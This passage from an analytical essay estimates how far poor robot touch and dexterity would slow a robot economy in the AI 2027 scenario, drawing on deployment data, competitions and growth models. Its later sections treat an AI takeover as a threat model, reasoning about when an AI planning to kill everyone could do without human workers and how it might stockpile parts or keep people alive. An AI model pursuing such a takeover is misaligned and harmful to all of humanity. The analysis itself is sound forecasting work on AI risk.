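The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in the same debate that the better the AI is, the less capable its robots need to be. He thought a very powerful AI could manage with existing bodies, a roughly human-level AI would need human-like ones, even if they cost millions of dollars each, and a weak AI would need bodies far better than ours. People operating robots remotely have only human intelligence, so the lack of such workers is no evidence against his view of very powerful AI, the kind in AI 2027. Ajeya Cotra, who also forecasts AI, likewise thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do.

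I think the argument is weak evidence about today's robot bodies and even weaker evidence about touch. It would become stronger if robots got cheap and their controls got fast, but companies still didn't hire remote operators.

### How the test can mislead

An operator's success can make a robot's sensors look better than they are. A surgeon who sees tissue dent knows roughly how it would feel, having touched similar things since childhood. Bergholz and colleagues' results fit this, since people with no surgical training gained the most from force feedback. An AI would have to acquire this knowledge, and recordings of touch are scarce. Still, KS, the woman born without touch or proprioception, learned to write and draw, so a lifetime of touch may not be essential.

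Operators may also see more than the robot could on its own. In Vats and colleagues' experiment, a motion-capture system made the virtual room accurate by tracking markers on the robot and the cylinder to within a millimetre. A robot in an unfamiliar factory would have to work out its own position and those of nearby objects from its own cameras.

But an operator may fail at a task that the robot's body could do. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that operators usually have no force feedback at the wrist, no sense of touch, and little control over the fingers beyond opening and closing them. From videos, Holson guesses that operators are accurate to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for handling towels but not for inserting plugs. A robot that learns only by copying its operators inherits the same limits.

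An AI could read every encoder, motor current and touch sensor directly, and adjust each finger separately within milliseconds. In *Mana* (2026), for example, human operators struggled to control the force on thin tools, which slipped and bounced, and they succeeded with tongs only about 30% of the time. A trained program succeeded about 70% of the time across tongs, pliers, clothes pegs and syringes. Tests with human operators alone would have greatly underestimated what the hand could do.

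I therefore give more weight to an operator's success than to a failure. Operators have succeeded at many tasks in which they can see the contact, and their main problem there is speed. Their poor record at pushing in a plug behind a cabinet leaves open whether current hands are good enough for it. Overheated motors and broken fingers are clearer evidence of the body's limits, because an AI could work around them only by using the robot more gently or designing a better one.

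## What demonstrated and deployed robots can do

*Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026), assessed how well robots do 14 tasks without an operator, which depends on their software as well as their bodies. It considered the best robot of any shape for each task and left out most industrial robots, which follow a script or a human operator. Its five grades describe how far robots have progressed on a task, from the laboratory to paid work.

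| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task works fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting parcels; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom |
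| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Taking a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do it commercially and meet quality standards | Picking fragile and heavy goods; underwater inspection |

The three tasks that need a precise fit (furniture, cables and small objects) are all in the two lowest grades. But watering plants is too, and one robot poured water over the leaves and the floor, which looks more like poor aim than poor touch.

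No robot has tried the full PC task of connecting three kinds of cable inside a cramped case so that the computer boots. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 has plugged in and removed power, USB and network cables on a computer's front panel. In another experiment, a robot inserted four types of rigid connector successfully every time, but took 27 seconds for each. The best furniture robot, at Berkeley, positions one type of plank while a person drives the screws.

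Skild AI's robot can put earphones into their charging case and correct them if they go in crooked. A ByteDance robot threads shoelaces through eyelets with 83% success, at about a fifth of human speed. Neither company has shown its robot doing the same with unfamiliar objects. Figure released an hour of uncut video in which its humanoid handled parcels, treating cardboard boxes roughly and plastic packages gently. Figure claims 95% accuracy, but the robot was about four times slower than an average worker.

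Robots that handle objects are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. But at a quarter of human speed, a robot working 20 hours does only five hours of human work, which is less than one shift.

Household robots do best with cloth, which tolerates imprecise handling and is easy to see. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π0 and π0.5 models, reports 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robot has also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours, with 99.4% success at roughly 60% of human speed. The robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so the 60% figure implies that a person takes about a minute, which seems slow. DYNA's commercial results are more convincing. Its robots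 folded over 200,000 towels for ten clients in three months, and 99% were good enough.

*Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes the much bleaker figure in its title from Stanford's AI Index. The figure probably comes from the BEHAVIOR challenge, whose winner completed 12.4% of the tasks, according to Robot Learning Collective's *Winning Behavior 1K Challenge*. That challenge takes place in simulation, so it is weak evidence about what real hands can do.

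Robots that only have to move around are much further along. Wheeled robots deliver meals in parts of Japan, drones deliver food in Dallas, thousands of driverless trucks work in mines, and underwater robots inspect pipes. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot can safely be 10 centimetres off when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. A robot crossing a room also has no contact forces to control. Poor touch would therefore hardly affect the self-driving vehicles in AI 2027's count of a million robots a month.

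### The Robot Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson proposed, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, 15 everyday tasks that he believed robots with cameras and simple grippers could not yet do. He filmed himself doing each one. To win a medal, a robot had to do the task on its own, in a video without cuts, in at most ten times as long as Holson took. The table shows which companies had succeeded by the time he posted a second round.

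| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Push door with a round knob (IHMC Robotics) | Self-closing push door (nobody) | Self-closing pull door (Physical Intelligence) |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt (Physical Intelligence) | Turn a sock inside out (Physical Intelligence) | Hang up a dress shirt (nobody) |
| Tools | Clean a window with spray and paper towels (Physical Intelligence) | Make a peanut butter sandwich (Physical Intelligence) | Unlock a door with a key (Physical Intelligence, in an easier version) |
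| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks (Sunday Robotics) | Use a dog poop bag (Physical Intelligence) | Peel an orange without tools (nobody) |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge (Physical Intelligence) | Clean peanut butter off its own gripper (Physical Intelligence) | Wash a greasy pan (Physical Intelligence) |

Holson had expected the hardest tasks to take a year or a year and a half, but robots completed most of them within three months. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company further trained its latest general model, π0.6, on each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data.

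Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter and turning a key would require force sensing, but when he visited the company, he learned that its robots have none. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, that cameras on the wrists let the robot "kind of see forces by seeing how everything smushes". The rubber on the fingers bends when the robot grips something, and the knife visibly dents the bread. This is strong evidence that such tasks are possible without touch, although the method works only where a camera can see something bend.

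The robots' average success rate was 52%, and on average they got 72% of the way through a task. A robot with that success rate has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so a company can easily get a good video from an unreliable robot. To its credit, Physical Intelligence published the average, which many companies don't.

The medal for the key task doesn't show how limited the robot's performance was. The robot turned the key at about a fifth of human speed. Rivière and Denain noticed that it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned those particular locks. In Holson's original version, someone drops a ring with at least two keys into the robot's hand, and the robot has to find and align the right one without putting them down. Holson still listed a one-handed version of this task as unclaimed in *Benjie's Humanoid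 Olympics*.

Physical Intelligence blamed the robot's body for two failures. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a metal tool. GMT8 Press's *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a robot from the Chinese company Xingdong Era peeled an orange without tools, 35% faster than Physical Intelligence's robot had with one. A different body could therefore peel an orange without a tool, but this doesn't show whether touch sensors, stronger fingers or better software made the difference.

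The second round includes hammering in a nail, separating an egg and putting a cover on a duvet. Hammering still seems hard for robots. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, more than 2,000 robots competed in 50 events, according to the robotics professor Jonathan Roberts. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that the robots broke sprint records but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. Hammering requires a strong grip, good aim and enough speed, so limited touch is only one possible reason they struggled with it.

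### Amazon's warehouse arms

Amazon's Vulcan robots, which put goods on warehouse shelves and take them off, are among the few robots with detailed published results from real work. Amazon calls Vulcan its first robot with a sense of touch, though most of the sensing it describes is force sensing. The company reports that Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of items in its warehouses.

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that fills the shelves. The shelves are crowded fabric compartments with elastic bands across the front. One machine turns the item the right way round and another pulls the bands aside. The main arm grips the item between two paddles, pushes the contents of the compartment over with a metal plank, and feeds the item in with conveyor belts built into the paddles. A sensor at the base of the plank measures push and twist, and another measures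 grip force. The engineers designed the process so that the arm never has to turn an object in its grip.

Human observers checked the results of 100,000 attempts:

| Result | Enough free space | Robot had to push items aside | All attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 90.7% | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Failed, but kept hold of the item | 5.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Dropped or damaged something, or left another defect | 3.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

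In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. At that speed and these failure rates, each robot would drop about ten items an hour on the floor. The system still saves labour, because one person checks the incoming goods and feeds three robots, which together stow about 670 items an hour.

Rivière and Denain put reliability in warehouse deployments like these at over 99%, based on interviews with roboticists. The success rate from Amazon's count is well below that, even ignoring harmless failures. The robots may have improved in the months between the two estimates, but the difference is a good reason to prefer counted attempts to general impressions.

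Force sensing clearly helps Vulcan. From camera images alone, the robot underestimated the space it could make in a compartment by 36 millimetres on average. With force data from an earlier attempt, the average error fell almost to zero, although single estimates still varied widely. But soft items don't transmit force reliably. In one case, a soft toy in a plastic bag caught on the edge of a compartment, bent downwards and slid out, and the robot didn't detect it. Hudson and colleagues think that the robot, which already has force sensing, also needs to watch the item with cameras as it goes in.

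The picking version uses a camera and a suction cup. *After a Million Robots, Amazon Is Still Working on Picking* (Zhong, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reports that the robot got the item out in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts (90.9%) in early 2025. About 19% of requests had already gone to people because the robot could not find a workable plan. If each remaining request got one attempt, failed attempts account for only 7% of all requests. Better touch could help with some of those failures, but hardly with the 19% of requests the robot never attempted.

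Amazon now has more than a million robots, but most carry things, and only a few thousand are arms that pick up goods or parcels. Zhong reports that Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms in 2026 and to expand its use of Vulcan in 2027. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented a system of several coordinated arms in October 2025, but Amazon had stopped using it by the following February.

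Dexterity, a robotics company, claims to be the only one with touch and force control "in production", but Vulcan seems to contradict this. The company says its system reads contact forces 500 to 2,000 times a second and typically places an item in 4.55 seconds, guided "entirely by feel". If so, force readings can already guide whole placements at a useful speed.

### A humanoid that plugs in batteries

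CATL, the world's largest maker of batteries for electric vehicles and energy storage, uses a humanoid robot called Xiao Mo to connect high-voltage test plugs to finished battery packs. This is the closest that deployed robots come to the plug and socket. The plugs are on flexible cables, which twist and sag. People used to do this job at some risk, because the current can arc.

CATL claims its robots work at human speed with 99% reliability, according to Rivière and Denain. Yicai Global's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant* reports that CATL also claims three times the daily workload of manual operation. Human speed and triple the workload are consistent if the robot works around the clock and a person works an eight-hour shift. At one connection a minute, 99% reliability would mean about 14 failures a day, which is tolerable if the robot can try again.

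It is less clear how many robots do this. All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL* quotes CATL's description of the project as "the world's first large-scale use of humanoid robots in battery production". Caixin Global's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) calls the same project a test and "a cautious push into industrial robotics". An AI-generated summary on Caixin's page adds that the robot lacks complex, human-like hands. According to AutoTechInsight's *CATL partners Galbot to deploy humanoid robots on battery production line*, CATL has since begun using a second humanoid, whose arms can together lift 50 kilograms.

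CATL has shown that a robot can handle a floppy cable on a production line, where the sockets are in known positions on the outside of the battery pack. Even if the company's numbers are right, plugging a cable into a hidden socket behind a cabinet is harder.

### New software and new sensors in 2026

Better software has improved results a lot without changes to the robots' hardware. Physical Intelligence repeated its Olympic tasks with a standard vision-and-language model that lacked π0.6's broad training on robot data. That model never completed a task and got only 9% of the way on average, compared with 72% for π0.6. The gains in Amazon's warehouses are smaller because those robots already work fairly well. In a randomised test, a program that learned which stows were risky raised Vulcan's rate from 308 to 326 items an hour. A learned method for choosing grips raised the success rate of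 Robin, a parcel-lifting arm, from 92.3% to 93.7%.

Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes robots that learn precise jobs, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw, from their own attempts. *A Polish-founded robot that drives screws faster than humans*, a company blog post, reports that the robots can now drive screws, insert network cables and thread zip ties faster than people. This may mean faster than people operating the robot, which is much easier than beating people who use their own hands. Still, plugging in a network cable is close to the work that AI 2027's factories would need.

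General-purpose AI models are starting to help too. In *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, says that a robot can now work out from "I'm thirsty" that it should find a drink and pick it up, whereas three years earlier a programmer had to write those steps by hand. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had general models supervise a robot model and overrule it when they expected a movement to fail. With earlier general models supervising, the robot model lost most of its performance. The best ones still usually made results slightly worse, but they helped with tasks the robot model couldn't do alone.

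At least one company that Brooks criticised for relying on video has since added touch. Figure's Helix 02, from early 2026, uses touch sensing and palm cameras, according to Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. In one demonstration it carried out 61 actions in four minutes without help. Figure credits the new sensors for its more dexterous behaviour, but the company has an interest in promoting them. The software was also new, so the demonstration can't show how much the sensors contributed. Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics have chosen wrist cameras instead, so the industry evidently hasn't agreed on whether robots need touch.

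### Why robots still fail

Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot that has practised one task in one place, and it often isn't clear whether it could handle a different lock or table. Holson also told Scientific American that a different sock or different lighting might make Physical Intelligence's robots fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data. If a task needs nine hours of data now, two such steps would bring it to 900 hours. A hundred operators could collect that in about a day, which is manageable for one task, but a robot economy would involve thousands of tasks.

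Some failures that look like poor transfer may be failures to sense what is different. In the simulated tests with soft objects, touch helped most consistently when conditions changed. But companies have already achieved some transfer with cameras alone, as with the laundry in a new home.

The robot's body is the main limit in some tasks. In one test in Generalist's *Research Preview*, how fast a robot sorts small fasteners depends on how strong its motors are. Hands with many joints also cause problems. In 2008 Holson worked on a robot with one 22-joint, cable-driven hand and one big two-finger gripper. The hand was so hard to control, and its cables so hard to keep tight, that he used the gripper for most tasks. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that simple grippers could have chopped vegetables years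 ago if robots had had the intelligence to control them. Hausman's company sells that intelligence, but its own results support him on most of Holson's tasks.

Testing real robots is slow and expensive, so it is hard to measure how much each cause contributes. Public rankings are not a reliable substitute. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning* describes apparent gaming of RoboArena, a ranking in which volunteers compare robot models.

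Vulcan's results come closest to breaking down failures by cause, and they suggest that contact is a serious difficulty. The robot's failure rate was more than three times as high when it had to push things aside as when it had a clear space. Some of those failures came from hidden items and poor estimates of space rather than a lack of touch. Touch sensors would probably prevent some of the rest, but nobody has tested how many.

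Factories can avoid much of the transfer problem, because engineers can keep the parts, positions and lighting the same. Rivière and Denain also mention the view that a lack of dexterity holds back automation in few of the remaining factory jobs, since specialized machines already do most of the repetitive work. The opposing view is that more general robots would let small firms automate even if they can't afford a custom production line. Building sites change every day, which makes them much less suitable for today's robots. In AI 2027, people build the first new factories, so the robots would start in factories, where they work best.

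## How long a sensing shortfall would delay a robot economy

Clumsy hands could hold back a robot economy in two ways. A robot that fumbles takes longer over each job, so a factory needs more robots for the same output. If robots can't do a job at all, people have to do it, or engineers have to redesign the product or process so the job isn't needed. Models of how fast such an economy could grow suggest that slow robots would hold it back much less than jobs robots can't do.

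### From directed workers to self-copying factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors call rough, divides the growth into three stages. At first, AI directs human workers. Then robots take over the physical work and build more robots. Eventually, in the nanotechnology stage, very small machines build almost anything.

Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold:

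| Source of the gain | Increase | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More productive workers | About 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | About 3× | The top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | About 2× | People who lose office jobs to AI switch to manual work |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. This looks optimistic, because the best firms presumably employ many of the best workers, so multiplying the two gains counts some productivity twice. Ten times the output would also take far more machines and electricity. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, models the early build-out and finds that electricity generation would take about four years to double. But even a threefold gain would be large, and it would not require robots with good hands.

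For the robot stage, Forethought uses two methods to estimate an initial doubling time of about a year. The first starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 added value equal to about half the value of its buildings and machines. If all of that added value were new buildings and machines, the stock would double in about two years. Forethought thinks superhuman management could make this two to four times faster.

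The other estimate is of how long a humanoid would take to earn back the cost of building it. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes that a robot works three times as many hours and is twice as productive, which makes its work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to build, it earns that back in five months. But today's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's robots would have to earn enough to cover new factories immediately. Building factories quickly also costs more. These costs raise the estimate to one or two years, and savings on human engineers and managers bring it back to about one year.

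This calculation assumes that robots can do every physical task as well as a person. The robots in Rivière and Denain's survey were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. If Forethought's robot were three times slower, its value would fall to $80,000 a year and the payback period would grow from 5 months to 15. If it were ten times slower, the payback period would be about four years, not counting any extra cost for factories.

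### AI 2027's doubling time

Kokotajlo and colleagues reach a similar figure by weight. Tesla's Shanghai factory makes about 750,000 cars a year at roughly 2 tons each, or 1.5 million tons. They estimate the factory's weight from the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The factory has 4.5 million square feet, so at the same weight per square foot it would weigh about 590,000 tons, and they expect it to be lighter because it isn't a skyscraper. The factory therefore produces its own weight in cars in well under a year.

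This is a weak argument for a robot economy, because the factory mostly shapes and assembles materials made by other plants. A fair comparison would include the weight of the steelworks, battery plants, mines and power stations. A ton of cars is also easier to make than a ton of precision machine tools.

Kokotajlo and colleagues treat a doubling time of one year as a starting point. They note that some plants and insects double in weeks, and suggest very advanced robots might eventually do the same. They also expect trade to speed up early growth, since a young robot economy can buy parts and salvage old equipment from the much larger human one. In their scenario, growth speeds up about 30 times, so an economy that now doubles every 20 years would double in about eight months.

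Binder's calculation is more thorough and includes suppliers. It uses US government tables of what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and the equipment each uses. With 2017 production methods, output would double roughly every year if robots and computers replaced all workers and the economy reinvested everything it made. If people consumed half the output, doubling would take about 20 months.

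The full version, Part 1 of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), also estimates the effect of much more expensive machine labour. If factories run their present hours, making both robot bodies and computing ten times as costly lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1. Most of what such an economy has to build is machinery, metal and buildings, and robots are a small part.

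Needing ten clumsy robots to do the work of one good one would have a similar effect on cost. The delay would be noticeable but not dramatic, with three doublings taking a little over six years instead of three and a half. The real effect would be somewhat larger, because slow robots also hold up other equipment, such as machine tools, and Binder's calculation leaves this out.

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the doubling time at four to eight months once the economy adapts its methods to cheap robots. Some of the gain from adapting comes from using more labour and less equipment, which would help less if the robots were clumsy.

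Binder acknowledges that current robots may lack dexterity but considers the problem "straightforwardly solvable given advanced artificial intelligence". So neither Binder nor Forethought provides evidence that touch won't matter, but their models are useful for working out how much it would matter if robots remained slow or needed human help.

### A million robots a month

The robot economy first has to start. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025.

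| Type | Made in 2025 | Per month | Recent doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1,300 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 6,800 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 48,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 1.3 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 2.8 million | 3.5 years |

The world already makes more than a million drones and more than two million wheeled robots a month. AI 2027's milestone of a million robots a month is therefore easy or extremely hard to reach, depending on the type of robot. A million humanoids a month would be 750 times the 2025 rate. Even if humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach that level only around 2030. Denain and Rivière doubt that this pace will last, because production started from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

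They also consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and demand for them exploded. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Anything above 15 million would need unusual luck and probably simple designs without very dexterous hands. In the race ending, production reaches 12 million robots a year two years earlier, though not all of them are humanoids.

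Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they don't account for robots helping to build robots. If the whole expansion went five times faster, as factory conversion does in AI 2027, three years of growth would take about seven months, and the scenario's figure would be achievable. But some steps are hard to speed up. Building a new factory takes 6 to 9 months in China and usually more than two years in the West, and converting an American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. These projects are already fast, and a fivefold speed-up would mean refitting a car plant in five to nine weeks.

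Parts could run short before factory space does. The table shows how many humanoids a year the current world supply of each part could equip if no other industry used it. The last column shows how much supply would have to grow to equip 12 million humanoids a year.

| Part | Humanoids a year | Growth needed for 12 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 24× |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 24× |
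| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 12× |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | About 10× |
| High-resolution encoders | 1,250,000 | About 10× |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 8× |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 2.6× |

A reducer is a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière expect a demand shock to raise reducer output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, since making reducers requires precise machining but no clean rooms.

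A shortage of torque sensors or encoders would literally be a sensing bottleneck, but it would come after the reducer shortage. Cameras wouldn't run short, because the world makes 7 billion a year. Denain and Rivière give no ceiling for touch sensors.

Better hands would make the reducer problem worse. The robot used for these figures has fairly simple hands, whereas Tesla's current Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (powered joints or the motors that move them) in each hand. Denain and Rivière think each robot might need three times as many reducers or more if most manufacturers built hands like that. At three times as many, the same supply would equip about 170,000 humanoids instead of 500,000. An AI that wanted as many robots as possible would therefore have good reason to give most of them simple grippers, even if it knew how to build a hand that could feel.

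Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* gives a far higher number, based on weight. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at 1,500 kilograms each. If car factories could turn half of that weight into 80-kilogram robots, they would make about 840 million a year. That is almost 1,700 times what the present supply of reducers allows, so weight doesn't seem to be a good guide to how many robots the car industry could make in the first years of production.

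### Illustration: how many human hands would the robots need?

Suppose that robots can't do some share of the work because they can't feel well enough, and that people do it instead. The number of people needed is

N = R × h × f / (1 − f)

where R is the number of robots, h is how many workers' hours each robot does, and f is the share of all hours that needs human hands.

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose there are 12 million robots, one year's output at the scenario's rate. By running day and night, each works the hours of three people, so together they do the work of 36 million. If 5% of all hours need human hands, the robots' work is the other 95% of a total equal to 37.9 million workers. About 1.9 million people, a small fraction of the American workforce, would have to do the rest.

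The number of people then doubles whenever the number of robots does:

| Share of hours needing human hands | 12 million robots | After 3 doublings | After 8 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.4 million people | 3 million | 93 million |
| 5% | 1.9 million | 15 million | 485 million |
| 20% | 9 million | 72 million | 2.3 billion |
| 50% | 36 million | 288 million | 9.2 billion |

After eight doublings there would be about 3 billion robots. The figure of 485 million people is roughly three times the number with jobs in the United States. If the number of robots doubled every year from the end of 2028, the eighth doubling would be complete at the end of 2036, long after the scenario ends. If it doubled every six months, the eighth doubling would be complete at the end of 2032.

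By early 2030, the scenario's robot economy would have doubled only once or twice at the slower rate, or two or three times at the faster one. Filling a 5% gap would then take roughly 4 to 15 million people. Recruiting them would be a big job but would hardly limit growth. A 50% gap would be a serious problem within a few doublings. If AI direction made each person twice as productive, as Forethought suggests, half as many people would be needed in each case, so the robot economy could double once more before needing the same number.

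Nobody has measured f, and it would change as engineers redesigned the work. The 5% figure is a guess, and the answer depends heavily on it.

The table also assumes that people remain available. If the AI killed them while 5% of the hours still needed human hands, it would lose much more than 5% of its output. A robot missing one cable doesn't work, and a power station that nobody can repair eventually stops. Before an AI could do without people, f would have to fall almost to zero, or at least the remaining human tasks would have to be ones it could postpone.

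### Illustration: how long would better fingertips take?

Better hands could shrink that share. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that a superintelligence couldn't develop them by thought alone. ARIA, a British research agency, has funded three groups working on touch sensors, two with new materials and one with magnetic fields. AI could suggest where to put the sensors and how to reduce the wiring. But simulations can't fully replace testing how a material holds up to a month of intense use, so the designers would still have to build prototypes and wear them out.

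Suppose, again purely as an illustration, that human engineers would need ten years to develop a durable hand with good enough touch. A superintelligence does everything ten times faster except the physical testing, which takes as long as before. If testing makes up a share p of the ten years, the work takes

T = 10 × (p + (1 − p)/10) years

With testing at 30%, the tests would take 3 years and everything else 0.7 years, for a total of 3.7 years. With testing at 10%, the total would be 1.9 years. Even faster thinking could not bring these totals below 3 years and 1 year, because it would not shorten the tests.

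AI 2027 leaves about one year between superintelligence in December 2027 and mass production of robots, and about two and a half years before the takeover in mid-2030.

| Testing share | Time needed | Hand ready, if work starts in December 2027 | Compared with mid-2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 3.7 years | August 2031 | More than a year late |
| 17% | 2.5 years | Mid-2030 | Just in time |
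| 10% | 1.9 years | November 2029 | About seven months early |

In all three cases, the hand comes too late for the robots being built at a million a month at the end of 2028. Those robots would have to start work with poorer hands and perhaps get new ones later. Making the new fingertips by the million would also take time. Unless the factories were built during testing, this would add another 6 to 9 months and eliminate the margin in the last row.

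The delay could be shorter because companies are already working on touch, so some of the ten years' work would be done before December 2027. If they had done two years' worth by then, the 30% case would take about 3 years instead of 3.7. Engineers can also speed up testing by trying hundreds of designs side by side and by pressing a fingertip far harder and more often than a robot would, as Cottrell and Tippur did. If such methods halved the testing time, the 30% case would take 2.2 years and finish before the takeover.

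But nobody knows whether the starting figure should be ten years. In a discussion of Todd's estimate, also titled *How quickly could robots scale up?*, one participant wondered whether today's robots were too clumsy for the jobs that limit robot production, and whether fixing that would take a decade or more. Another thought that software was the main bottleneck and that expensive prototypes had probably already matched the dexterity of the human hand. If that is right, most of the remaining work is on control and cost, and the delay could be months. But if durable skin requires a material that nobody has found yet, ten years may be too low.

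Until better robot hands are developed, people can do the work that robots can't. With testing at 30%, those hands arrive about two and a half years after the zones reach a million robots a month. At one doubling a year, filling a 5% gap would by then take about 12 million people. So a 3.7-year delay in developing the hand might slow growth very little while still keeping the AI dependent on people throughout.

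### Building around poor hands

An AI could also give robots work that needs less feeling. Binder points out that much of today's production demands dexterity because people designed it around workers with hands. A robot doesn't need to pick up a drill and squeeze the trigger if engineers bolt the drill to its arm. Binder also compares robots with amputees who farm and weld using a split hook, which is two stiff fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Binder thinks robot hands are already better than this hook. But the hook's user has a human brain and gets some feeling from the cable, which pulls on the body.

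A switchboard could be redesigned so that it has no plug hidden behind the cabinet. Makers of server racks already use connectors with guide pins, which line up by themselves when someone slides a unit into its slot, so a robot would only have to push in a straight line. A switchboard built this way might cost more and take up more space, but that would be worth it in an economy short of dexterous labour.

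Such changes are most worthwhile when a factory makes the same thing many times. A fixture that holds a gearbox at exactly the right angle is worth having if a million gearboxes pass through it. Fixtures would therefore suit a robot economy that makes millions of copies of a few machines. At high enough volumes, a specialised machine can replace the hand altogether.

The robots don't need to look like people either. *Thoughts on AI 2027* objects that the scenario relies too much on humanoids, since there are already billions of "human-shaped things that can follow instructions quite well", and predicts that other shapes will dominate, such as small bodies with long arms. In the discussion of Todd's estimate, the participant who blamed software described a "minimum viable" humanoid that could do factory and construction work. It might wear out after a year, need frequent charging, and take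 twice as long over some movements because of its fat fingers. Such a robot would probably be good enough for most of the early growth, because slow robots change Binder's doubling time so little.

Redesigning parts to suit robots takes time too. During 2028 the AI is converting car factories full of parts designed for human hands, and its suppliers are human companies with their own products. Every new connector needs new moulds, and the machines it goes into need testing. An AI would presumably change the parts that cause the most trouble first and leave people to deal with the rest.

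### The last few percent

The last tasks to be automated are likely to be the hardest. Engineers automate the easy and frequent jobs first, so the remaining 5% would mostly be rare jobs in awkward places, each different. Fixtures are little use for these, and robots would have few examples to learn from.

Repair is the obvious example of work that depends on touch, because a mechanic has to reach into a dirty machine and undo a connector by feel. In the same discussion, someone who regularly visits factories in Monterrey, Mexico, recalled flights there on which about 80% of the passengers looked like technicians, many on their way to service automated machines. If a touch sensor or a motor fails, two technicians may have to fly in. Todd replied that with enough robots there would be repair shops everywhere, as there are for cars. That would cut the travel, but mechanics would still have to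 work by feel.

A robot economy can avoid some repairs by throwing broken machines away. If a $30,000 robot pays for itself in six weeks, as Binder calculates, there is little reason to spend days mending its hand. Robots can also swap whole modules, such as a forearm or a fingertip cartridge. Replacement works much less well for a power station or a chip factory, where the broken part may sit deep inside equipment that took years to build.

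Binder replies that the last few percent of tasks need not hold up growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. Binder expects that somebody would have automated the remaining tasks by then. Growing 20-fold takes about 4.3 doublings, so if output doubled every year from the end of 2028, labour would not run short until early 2033.

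Having people do the jobs that robots can't yet do depends on people being willing to do them and able to learn them, and AI direction would help with the learning. This works well for a country that wants to get rich, but an AI planning to kill everyone in mid-2030 would have only a year and a half after the zones reach full production to get robots doing the jobs that are hardest to automate. It could stockpile spare parts or keep some people alive to do repairs. Otherwise, it would have to wait until its robots could do those jobs.

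## Which takeover routes need dexterous robots, and when forecasters expect them

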